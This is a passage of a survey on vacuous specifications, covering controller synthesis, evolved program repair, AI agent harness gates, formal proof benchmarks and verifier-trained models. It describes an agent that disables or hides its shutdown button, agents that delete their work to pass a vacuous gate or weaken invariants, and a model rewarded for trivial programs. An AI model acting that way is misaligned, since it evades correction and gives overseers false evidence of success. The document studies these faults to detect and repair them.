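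Non-vacuous synthesis deals with a different fault, in which a controller breaks no assumption but, like the blinking design, ignores its inputs. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a controller that shares a resource between two processes and must eventually grant every request without ever giving two grants at once. A synthesis program may produce a controller that ignores the requests and alternates the grants. A later method by Bloem and other colleagues looks for a controller that satisfies the specification without satisfying any stronger version of it. This rules out the alternating controller, which also satisfies the stronger requirement that each process receives grants forever.

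The maze controller from slugs would fail too, since it satisfies the stronger formula that replaces the robot's goals with "false". But a controller that reaches its goals on some plays and blocks the environment on others could pass, because the plays that reach the goals violate the stronger formula. Non-conflictingness must hold on every finite play, so it rejects this controller.

In 2014 Bloem and colleagues concluded that no existing method met all their criteria for a good controller. Such a controller would be correct, keep working when its assumptions about the environment fail, keep trying to reach its goal when success isn't guaranteed, and help the environment satisfy those assumptions.

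### Robot supervisors that stopped trying

Conner and colleagues studied controllers that supervise robots. At each step, the supervisor starts an action, such as moving or picking something up, and receives a signal that the action succeeded or failed. They made six comparisons: a coffee maker with and without actions that can fail, a river-crossing puzzle, the delivery robot with and without storage doors to open, and a quadcopter. In each comparison, they tried two ways of encoding the actions as bits.

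An action that always fails can make any task impossible, so the specification has to account for failures. Conner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

- **Fair-Outcome** adds an assumption for each action: GF(attempt → X success).
- **System-Goal** adds no assumption and weakens the guarantee instead. Infinitely often, either the supervisor reaches its goal or some action fails.

The environment can satisfy the Fair-Outcome assumption vacuously, although the assumption seems to say that repeated attempts eventually succeed. In the river puzzle and both versions of the delivery task, the supervisor has to log each failed move before trying again. It doesn't attempt a move while logging, so "if attempt, then success" is true at that step. The environment can therefore make every move fail without violating the assumption, which makes the specification unrealizable.

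The obvious repair is to add a memory bit that turns on when an action starts and stays on until it succeeds. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X success), and logging a failure no longer satisfies it. This made the river puzzle and the delivery tasks realizable. But the supervisor decides whether to try again. If it gives up after a failure, the action can never succeed and the bit stays on forever. The environment then cannot satisfy the assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

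In the delivery task without doors, this happened in all 44 trials, which covered both encodings and 22 orders of declaring the variables. In one trial, the supervisor entered a three-state cycle with no exit. It kept trying to put an item down and never moved again, so the robot could not finish its delivery. Conner and colleagues found the same kind of trap in the version with doors and in the quadcopter.

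Adding a guarantee that the supervisor must not leave a pending action untried forever did not change the trap in the delivery task. Once the environment can no longer satisfy its assumptions, the supervisor no longer has to meet its liveness guarantees, including the new one.

Only System-Goal without the memory bit gave executable controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings. With the memory bit, one version of the delivery task with doors did not finish within its ten-hour limit. System-Goal avoids the problem because it includes no assumption about retries that the supervisor could make false. However, its guarantee is weak, because actions that keep failing forever satisfy it even if the supervisor never reaches its goal. The supervisor is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the total number of failures is finite.

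Conner and colleagues therefore added an auditor, which examines every state the finished strategy can reach. It checks that each action reports exactly one outcome, that no two actions run at once, and that the strategy always has a next step. It can also enforce a limit on immediate retries, though they set none in these comparisons. It also checks for cycles from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds any of these faults, the tool does not build the controller.

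Every strategy with such a trap came from a specification that had failed the well-separation test, but several other specifications that failed the test produced controllers that passed the audit. The auditor is therefore the more precise check for this fault, but it doesn't detect every way a controller can fail. A supervisor can pass and still cycle forever if the cycle has an exit towards the goal that it never takes. The auditor also doesn't check for non-conflictingness. For the quadcopter, "goal" includes an aborted flight, so a controller can pass the audit even if the mission can't succeed.

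### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a similar conditional in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on AI systems that accept correction from their operators. An agent has a shutdown button and the requirement "if somebody presses the button, shut down". The requirement is true if nobody ever presses the button, so an agent can satisfy it by disconnecting the button, hiding it or keeping people away from it. The well-separation test detects this problem by replacing "shut down" with something impossible. An agent that can prevent every press still satisfies the changed requirement.

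In the maze, blocking the second robot is just one of the winning strategies the synthesis tool may find, and nothing favors it over the others. The agent in the shutdown problem has a reason to prevent a press of the button, because it also values an ordinary task that it could not finish if somebody turned it off. It will therefore look for ways to avoid a press, and a more capable agent will presumably find more of them.

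The shutdown button also differs from the maze in that the agent should not help to make the "if" true. The maze's designer expects the second robot to visit the maze's corners, so a controller that helps it do so is behaving well. But nobody assumes that people will press a shutdown button, and a run without a press can be a complete success. An agent that helped to make the "if" true would press its own button or provoke someone into pressing it, even though the owner wants people to decide for themselves. Soares and colleagues also want to rule out this behavior.

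A condition like non-conflictingness would partly solve this problem. It could require that a button press remain possible after every finite run, which rules out a disconnected button. It would not rule out an agent that hides its mistakes, because people could still press the button but would see no reason to.

Soares and colleagues instead tried to remove the agent's motive to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button. They added a correction to the agent's utility after a press, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses the button. But the agent then also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that any new agents it builds will shut down.

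## Empty results and degenerate states in optimisers and AI agents

A synthesis tool works out in advance which strategies win, but many other methods search by trial and error. They generate candidate programs or behaviours, score each one, and build on those that score best. If the scoring rule finds nothing to penalise in an empty or motionless candidate, the search may settle on it, especially as such candidates are often easy to reach. For example, deleting a faulty function takes one edit, while repairing it may take several edits that are useless on their own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, also observes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted. Formal contracts and learned rewards can have the same loopholes, but the missing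 requirement is easiest to see in hand-written tests.

### Early cases from evolved programs and games

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs. GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which the program passes and at least one of which it fails because of the fault. It makes many variants of the program, runs the tests on each, and makes further variants from those that pass the most, until one passes them all. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer applied the method to low-level code in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), typically using five tests that the program passed and one that it failed.

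Excluding trivial repairs requires the tests that the program already passes. One of the faulty programs finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but runs forever if the first is 0. A variant that prints the second number and stops passes the test that the original failed without calculating anything, because the greatest common divisor of 0 and 55 is 55. An ordinary test, with inputs such as 12 and 8, excludes this variant.

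Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, described several GenProg repairs that no test ruled out. The first was for a web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which send data to the server. None of the five tests of normal behaviour covered these requests, and GenProg's repair removed support for them. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

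The sorting program that always returns an empty list was also a real result, produced when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. In another project, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted output. One variant deleted the trusted file and output nothing. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, perfect scores then appeared throughout the population, because the file was now missing for all the other variants too. Other variants slept forever, which used no processor time and so kept them within a limit meant to stop endless loops.

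Simulated evolution has produced similar results. A researcher named Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well but never moved. Another researcher, Ofria, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent.

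The program playfun used a recording of a human player to work out which numbers in a Nintendo game's memory should rise, then searched for button presses that made them rise. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never resumed. Pausing was more useful in Bubble Bobble, where playfun paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. A rule against losing permits both pauses, because it does not require a pause to end.

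| Case | Requirement that held | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | The attack fails | Legitimate POST requests still work |
| Sorting program | No number follows a larger one | The output contains the numbers from the input |
| Comparison with a file | The output does not differ from the trusted file | The trusted file exists and is intact |
| Sleeping program | The program uses little processor time | The program finishes by a deadline |
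| Jumping creature | The centre of gravity is high | The centre of gravity rises from where it started |
| Digital organism | The mutant replicates no faster than its parent in the test | The mutant replicates in the test as it does elsewhere |
| Tetris player | The game does not end in a loss | The game goes on |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the researchers who used GenProg eventually obtained working repairs by changing the scoring rule or forbidding certain behaviour. Ofria's second attempt shows that one change is not always enough. Researchers submitted these anecdotes because the results had surprised them, so the collection does not show how often searches end this way. GenProg also produced many sound repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider GenProg important mainly as proof that a program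 can generate useful patches for non-trivial faults.

Weimer recommends asking of every test whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program would pass a test that checks only that a certain bad string is absent from the output. This approach is the reverse of the vacuity check in model checking, because the tester keeps the tests and replaces the whole program with a worthless one.

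### Checks that pass when the work is missing

Many frameworks for AI agents that write and edit files treat a task as finished when the agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops*, by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes a harness (the software that runs an agent) that instead uses a separate check, called a gate. The agent cannot edit the gate, which does not read the agent's account of its work. If the work fails the check, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

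This arrangement stops an agent from finishing a task merely by announcing that it has finished, but the gate may still have a loophole. Let P be the condition that the gate checks, and let ∅ be the state in which the files the agent is responsible for are missing or empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the gate vacuous if P(∅) is true. They prove that an agent can then succeed by deleting its work:

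1. The harness protects the gate's code and reference data, but the agent may change its own files in any way, so it may delete them.
2. The gate evaluates P with the files gone. Because the gate is vacuous, P is true.
3. The gate returns a pass, and the harness records the task as done after one attempt.

The harness still meets its guarantee that no task counts as done without a gate's verdict. The log contains a genuine pass from an independent gate, so no later step can distinguish the deletion from a real success.

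One of their own tasks had this fault. The agent had to correct a ledger that did not balance. The gate checked that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, since both totals are zero and there are no transactions without a category. The easiest way to pass was therefore to delete every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check this. A requirement that appears only in the instructions depends on the agent's compliance, which the gate is supposed to test.

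Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from a list of abbreviations for known law reporters, the series in which courts' decisions appear, and then verified every citation that matched the pattern. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it an invented case in a reporter that was not on the list, it returned a pass because the citation did not match the pattern and the gate had nothing to verify. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name an unlisted reporter, so the gate was more likely to skip it.

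The citation gate does not quite fit the definition, because the document was full of text and only the list of matches that the gate made from it was empty. Testing the gate only on an empty file could show that it accepts empty files, but not that it overlooks citations in a full one.

### What the audit found

Bhardwaj and colleagues audited the gates in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which range from bookkeeping to software. The gates had passed review and were already in use. For most tasks, the team took work that the gate accepted, damaged it, and ran the gate again. Some edits were mechanical, such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler text. For others, the team showed five AI agents the purpose of a task but not its gate, and asked for edits that met the letter of the requirement while defeating its intent. On three unrelated tasks, the gate still accepted the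 work after an edit deleted the faulty item instead of correcting it.

The audit found 47 defects. In 34 of them, a gate accepted bad work, and in 14 of these it did so even after a partial repair. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as cases of vacuity, but the other 13 do not fit the definition because no bad work passed. In two of those, a gate rejected good work, and in 11, a gate reported that it could not carry out the check when it should have rejected the work.

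The measuring software had similar faults. At first it could read only one kind of gate, so 23 tasks it should have covered produced no results. A safeguard against unjustified exclusions did not examine those tasks either. After the team fixed this, 84 of the 233 mechanically edited files received the verdict that the gate could not run, and the software left them out of its calculations. Excluding these difficult cases made the rate of wrongly accepted work look perfect.

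The team also scanned the 2,811 test functions that guard the harness itself. In 14 of them, every assertion was about the members of a collection that might be empty. Such tests take two forms:

```
for x in items:
    assert ok(x)

bad = [x for x in items if not ok(x)]
assert not bad
```

If `items` is empty, the first test never reaches its assertion. The second always reaches its assertion, but passes because `bad` is empty too. Three of the 14 were security tests, including one that checks that no tool accepts a file path. They still passed after the team disabled the step that registers tools, which left no tools to check.

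Reviewers who read the gates and tests line by line missed these faults because each line was correct. The tests rightly required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category, but both requirements concern all the members of a collection, and no line required the collection to have any. In the citation gate, the search pattern and the verification of each match both worked as written. Finding the fault required comparing the code with its documented behaviour, which was to flag every citation that was not a real case.

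Knowing about the fault did not prevent it. A programmer who had spent the day correcting it elsewhere had written one of the 14 tests just a few hours earlier. The first version of the scanner looked only for tests of the first form, so it missed tests of the second form.

### Requiring a minimum of content

The fix is to replace P with "the work exists, and P". If the designer knows how much work there should be, the gate can require a minimum amount. The repaired ledger gate checks the ledger against a list of the original transactions to make sure none is missing. This is stricter than requiring a non-empty ledger, because it also catches an agent that deletes only the troublesome rows.

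After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. Bhardwaj and colleagues put little weight on this result because they had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. Without changing the gates, they tried a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure, leaving documents with headings but no text, for example, or programs with empty functions. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 35%).

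Ten of the 14 were again collections with no members. Three were legal documents with the required headings and nothing beneath them. The team had already fixed this fault in the gate for another kind of document, but not in the three similar gates. The original damage, which emptied the files, could not reveal the fault because it also removed the headings, and the gates did detect missing headings.

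The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of the damaged files did meet their requirements. One task was to remove fixed delays from a set of tests, and emptying the test functions does remove the delays. Another required type annotations in the first line of each function, and the damage left these intact. An empty result can therefore be a legitimate success by the stated requirement. If the owner also wants the tests to check something, that is a further requirement that no tool can infer from the rule against delays.

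A minimum can also exclude good work. Suppose the ledger mistakenly lists the same transaction twice, under two numbers. An accountant would delete one, but a gate that requires every original transaction to remain would reject the corrected ledger. Similarly, if the citation gate rejected every case in an unlisted reporter, it would catch the invented case but also reject real cases from reporters missing from the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore treat their reference lists as incomplete and reject only what a list contradicts.

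The team measured false rejections by making harmless edits to work that the gates had accepted. The repaired gates rejected none of 62 of these edited files in the main experiment and none of 35 in the later one. The 95% upper limits on the false rejection rate are 5.8% and 9.9%, so the gates could still be rejecting a fair amount of good work. Small edits to accepted work are also unlikely to produce the unusual but correct answers that a minimum would exclude.

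False rejections may be harder for a gate's author to foresee than false acceptances. Before the main audit, the team found six defects by reading the gates and testing them by hand. The documentation mentioned three of the four defects that let bad work through, and neither of the two that kept good work out. Six cases are too few to give a rate, but a plausible explanation is that authors think about the bad work a check might miss, while the correct answers it excludes are usually ones they never imagined.

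A language model could act as a second judge, and would probably detect an empty ledger. If work passes only when both the gate and the model accept it, even an unreliable model cannot increase the number of false acceptances, because anything that passes would also have passed the gate alone. The only errors the model can add are false rejections. If either could approve the work alone, a poor judge would let an agent bypass the gate.

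A requirement that something exist can have a loophole. The harness required every passing verdict to come with a reason that was not blank. It checked this by calling a function that belonged to the reason, so a programmer could supply a blank reason whose function always returned some text. Two AI agents that had not written the harness found this fault when the team asked them to audit it. The damaged files could not have revealed it, because only the work was damaged, not the software that reads the verdicts.

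### From a weak gate to an agent that exploits it

Bhardwaj and colleagues audited only one system, which they had built themselves. They also chose the tasks, wrote the gates and designed the mechanical damage. They acknowledge that a fault they had not imagined would be missing from both the gates and the damage. Their 23% figure applies to their own gates under one kind of damage, and another team's gates could be better or worse.

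The figure also measures what the gates would accept if an agent hollowed out its work, not how often agents do this. In a small trial, the team gave four of the tasks to each of four agents from different providers, and all 16 runs passed the gate on the first attempt. The faults in these tasks were easy to repair, so the agents had little to gain from a shortcut. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave on harder tasks, where an honest repair may be beyond their ability but deletion is just as easy.

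Repeated attempts make a weak gate riskier, because an agent needs only one acceptance. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting bad work accepted, ten attempts would have a chance of about 18%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the chance rises with each attempt, because the agent adapts to each rejection. An agent that revises its work until the gate accepts it searches much as GenProg does, with the gate as the scoring rule.

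An empty result can also be mistaken for a real failure. In one case, the harness did not pass an agent's software a setting it needed to start. The software exited without doing anything, and the harness recorded that the agent had used all its attempts and failed. In another, an agent appeared to fail every task in the trial while the others succeeded. The team had not given it permission to write files in the usual way, and when it did create a file, it put it in a directory that the gate did not read. The gate correctly rejected the unchanged work, but the team nearly published the result as a weakness of that agent. A count of failures, like a count of passes, needs evidence that the agent attempted the task.

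Some agents now write the specification as well as doing the work. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) has agents read a system's code and write a formal description of how it behaves, along with invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. A model checker then looks for states that violate the invariants. An agent under pressure to pass could write a description in which the system never leaves its starting state. The checker would then find no violation unless the starting state itself violated an invariant.

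Specula guards against this with two opposing checks. It records runs of the real code and requires the description to allow them, which rules out a description in which nothing happens. A description in which anything can happen would pass this check, but it would also allow bad states, which the model checker would report. The recorded runs are witnesses, much like a run that satisfies a cover property.

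These two checks are less effective against an agent that weakens the invariants, which Cheng and colleagues name as a danger. An invariant that is true of every state agrees with all the recorded runs and never fails. The researchers therefore require agents to cite the code, comments or bug reports behind each invariant. They also reproduce every violation on the real system to remove false alarms, and have found 249 bugs in 48 systems this way. However, reproducing violations cannot expose an invariant that is too weak, because such an invariant produces no violations.

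## Vacuous theorems and contracts in AI-written proofs

Language models now write many formal proofs, and often the statements they prove. Even a flawless proof establishes little if its statement is vacuous or if the contract it concerns requires almost nothing. A formal proof should still be much harder to fool than a gate, because it covers every input instead of a sample and a computer can check each step.

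### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and prove them. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows Lean's rules. Researchers score AI provers on collections of Lean problems, and these benchmarks seem to need no human grader because the kernel checks every answer.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain why the kernel's check isn't enough. In a benchmark, someone states a problem in English, a person or a language model translates it into Lean, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and a script counts the successes. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the Lean statement. The English problem may be wrong, the translation may be unfaithful, and the script may count successes that never happened.

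A proof may not even reach the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command could fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder without giving the usual warning. When another error also occurred, Lean silently dropped the theorem before the kernel checked it. At least three proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 counted as successes because of this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

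The guarantee also depends on the axioms in the file. If the file declares a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the statement by citing that axiom, and the kernel will accept the proof, just as a proof in PA + H can be valid even though H is false.

Suppose that the proof reaches the kernel and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The theorem may still be vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of the following form, where ℤ stands for the integers:

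```
theorem anything (x : ℤ) (neg : x < 0) (pos : x > 0) :
  x = x + 1
```

The two hypotheses contradict each other, as in the Frama-C contract that nobody could fulfil, so any conclusion follows from them. The theorem can't introduce an error into later work, because applying it requires a proof that some integer is both negative and positive. It does harm when people count the theorem itself as the result, as they do in a benchmark.

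A program contract can be nearly worthless without any contradiction. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a packing problem for which the contract, in simplified notation, was this:

```
method solve(n, k, L) returns (result)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
  ensures  result >= 0
{ result := 0 }
```

The last line is a language model's program, and Dafny verifies it. Dafny would also verify a program that returned any other non-negative constant. The constant output is a degenerate solution that the contract fails to exclude. This is not antecedent failure, because valid inputs exist.

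This difference affects how the faults can be detected. A program can find a contradiction between hypotheses without knowing what the author wanted, because the contradiction is in the formal statement. The packing contract may be correct for a different problem that requires only a nonnegative number, so someone has to compare it with the actual problem to find the fault.

### Faults in five Lean benchmarks

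Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five widely used Lean benchmarks. Other researchers have copied and corrected these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 versions with a total of 10,318 problems, and it produced 4,833 findings. They counted findings separately for each version, so a fault that survives in several copies is counted several times. For example, two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test problems, and each contributes the same 74 findings.

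Most of the findings are warnings about undefined operations. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so division by zero gives 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 also gives 0. The checker issues a warning when it can't prove that a divisor in the statement is never zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled a sample of 55 warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems. The other 13 were false alarms, because the statement excluded the bad case in a way the checker had missed.

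The checkers produced machine-verifiable evidence for 398 findings. Half of these, 199, are axioms, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. One axiom correctly states that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, but a prover that cites it has skipped part of the work. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but not its conclusion. The remainder includes theorems with contradictory hypotheses.

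A problem in an early version of the benchmark CombiBench shows how such a contradiction can arise. It comes from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad and concerns an infinite periodic word made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ for a given positive integer n. To express "shortest", the Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. A language model proved the theorem as follows.

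1. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so 0 is smaller than N.
2. By the hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period of the word.
3. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so under Lean's definition 0 is a period of every word.
4. The hypotheses contradict each other, so the conclusion follows.

The proof is valid but never uses what makes the problem hard. Restricting the hypothesis to numbers between 0 and N repairs the statement, and CombiBench now has a corrected version. A reviewer could easily miss the fault, because a mathematician who reads "no smaller period" would not think of 0 as a period.

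Faulty statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults, all impossible to prove as written, and two provers solved none of them. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other two. In the benchmark ProofNet, by contrast, many statements were weaker than the originals, and repairing them reduced the provers' success rates. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark, where their effects partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are right.

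The same thing can happen with research problems. Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle settled the Lean version of problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

### Faulty specifications for verified programs

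CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 programming problems. For each problem, an AI system writes a formal specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on these tasks and used the agents' objections to audit the benchmark. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be faulty, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings.

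In 48 of the 80, the specification expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake of this kind, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Another 12 had precedence errors, where Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the author expected. The most common of the remaining faults, in 21 problems, was misreading the English description.

Writing "and" instead of "if" has the opposite effect to antecedent failure. Suppose P is "the list is not empty". For an empty list, "if P then Q" is true whatever the program does, but "P and Q" is always false, so no program can satisfy a specification that requires it and covers empty lists.

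Specifications that no program can satisfy led to another kind of vacuous success. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that, for every program f, f meets the generated specification on all inputs if and only if f meets the reference on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the theorem is true even if the specifications are otherwise unrelated. One of the agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a witness program that meets each of them.

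Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Each agent correctly objected to the specification in 39 to 44 of these attempts, and in another 24 to 34 it proved that its program met the faulty specification. Such proofs were more common when the fault had weakened the specification, since a missing requirement leaves less to prove and doesn't obstruct the proof as an overly strict one does.

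Four problems, including one of the 80, were infeasible because of parts of the benchmark that the agents could not change. Two of them would have required settling a conjecture in number theory. In 13 problems with sound references, the English description could reasonably be read differently from the reference, so CLEVER rejected specifications that were arguably right.

### Training a model against a verifier

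Weak specifications matter more when a language model is trained on the verifier's results, because training then reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for 618 tasks and tested it on 265 others. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the contract or switched off verification also received 0.

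The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1% at the best point in training. Programs that merely compiled also earned some reward, so these figures are not exactly the share of tasks solved. Tan examined the model's answers to the five held-out tasks that the training software had logged throughout training. Many verified answers were only about a line long, including the packing program that always returns 0.

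Another task asked for the area of a farm left after roads took up some of the land. Its contract defined a function that calculates this area and required the result to equal the function's value, so the model called the function. Tan also counts this as exploiting the specification, but here the contract completely determines the right answer, and the program returns it. The task fails as a test of programming because the contract contains the solution.

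Some of the improvement therefore came from weak or revealing specifications. Five tasks are too few to show how much.

Tan next had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and how much of the solution they gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. At the end of training on them, the small model had an average held-out reward of 9.7%. A later system reached 31.1%, but it differed in several ways.

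| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 4, with error messages |
| Measure | Average reward, with credit for compiling | Share of tasks verified |
| Before training | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Best point in training | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| End of training | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Tan acknowledges that the increase from 9.7% to 31.1% doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts. The table suggests two other reasons for the increase. The small model had done much better earlier in training and then deteriorated, so the gap between the best results is far smaller than the gap between the final ones. The later system also rarely repaired a failed program, since 87 of its 90 successes in the logged runs on held-out tasks came on the first attempt. The increase from 5.4% to 31.1% is more informative because it compares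 the same system before and after training.

The fall from 58.1% to 9.7% doesn't measure exploitation either. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, the new collection drew on other sources, and the first figure is a peak while the second comes from the end of training.

### Looking for contradictions

Several of the checks need only the formal statement and a prover. *ProofPatch*, a review tool by Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), applies the smoke test from program verification to theorems. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with "false" and tries to prove the result, first with the theorem's original proof and then with nine automatic provers. Like other smoke tests, it misses any contradiction that these provers can't derive.

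In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition Q, and check whether the same proof still compiles. A non-vacuous proof should fail, since nothing in the hypotheses concerns Q. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion and most likely derived a contradiction. This check would catch the CombiBench proof above.

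They devised the test after a mistake in their own project, which translates a standard online reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in a quarter of the complex plane by distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a list of all these zeros in increasing order of their real parts. No such list exists, because the quarter contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part. Of the methods they compared, only the opaque conclusion exposed the mistake.

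An automatic prover would probably not have found this contradiction, because it depends on where the zeros lie. The opaque test didn't require finding it, because the AI system that wrote the proof already had. But the test detects only contradictions that the proof uses. If a proof reaches its conclusion without using the contradiction, it will fail when Q replaces the conclusion, and the vacuous theorem will pass the test.

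Mei and Douglas also flag theorems that Lean can prove with a trivial command. This is a much cruder sign of vacuity, because some correct theorems are easy to prove. On two collections of statements without finished proofs, where the opaque test could not run, 13 of the 27 vacuity flags were false alarms.

### Counterexamples and impossibility proofs

Searching for a counterexample reveals false statements but not vacuous ones. A counterexample has to satisfy the hypotheses, and nothing can satisfy hypotheses that contradict each other.

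The search can also find other faults, including some in the English source. One textbook-style problem that Mei and Douglas tested stated, in effect, that a single constant C bounds certain approximation errors. For the function eᶻ, this implies that z is at most Cz² for every real z between 0 and 1, which is false when z is smaller than 1/C. The language models that compared the Lean version with the English found nothing wrong because the translation was faithful, but a numerical check found the error.

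*ProofPatch* also deletes hypotheses one at a time. If the original proof still works without a hypothesis, the theorem doesn't need it. A model checker's vacuity test can similarly show that part of a formula doesn't affect the result. If deleting a hypothesis produces a counterexample, the theorem needs it. An unnecessary hypothesis may indicate a mistake, but many correct theorems have one.

For programs, an agent can try to prove that a specification is impossible to meet. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, each written as a condition on an arbitrary implementation. An agent that can't complete a task may submit a proof that no implementation satisfies the specification, or that the reference program is wrong. The Lean kernel checks the proof, and a person then corrects the benchmark. During the benchmark's construction,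 such proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method suits CLEVER's "P and Q" mistakes, which make a specification too strong. It would not flag the packing contract, because that contract is so easy to meet.

### Comparing the statement with its purpose

Finding a contract that is too weak requires a description of what its author wanted, such as an English requirement. The tool that Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) present in *claimcheck* compares the contract with the requirement by back-translation. One language model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. They argue that if a model is instead shown the requirement and the formal statement together, it tends to find the requirement in the formal text because it has just read it.

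Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. The verifier accepted all 182 faulty Dafny pairs. They also included rewritten statements with the same meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. In Dafny, they kept a rewritten contract only if the verifier proved it equivalent to the original and could not also prove its postcondition false. The second condition excludes the vacuous equivalence that Sosso and colleagues found.

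Each method's score was the average of its acceptance rate on faithful pairs and its rejection rate on unfaithful ones. Back-translation scored 87.9% to 93.1%, depending on the language, while a single model that read both texts scored 79.6% to 84.0%. Giving the single model the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors raised its range to 83.0%–88.9%, so part of the difference came from better instructions. Scores fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points when the model that wrote the description could also read the requirement, which supports the argument for hiding the requirement from that model.

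The improvement came mostly from accepting more faithful statements. In Lean, back-translation caught 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, while the better-instructed single model caught 95.9%, so the single model would have been the better choice there for someone mainly concerned with keeping bad statements out. With the strongest judge, back-translation's advantage nearly disappeared when the judge was also shown the formal statement.

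A specification can also be tested by running it on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) converts specifications for Rust programs into code that accepts or rejects particular inputs and outputs. It tests each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, including cases that competitive programmers devised to defeat one another's solutions. The wrong outputs are the most useful for catching weak contracts. For example, a test in which 0 is the wrong answer to the packing problem would expose that problem's weak contract. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that these tests caught. In 77.8% of the 581 tasks, the best AI system wrote a specification that passed every test.

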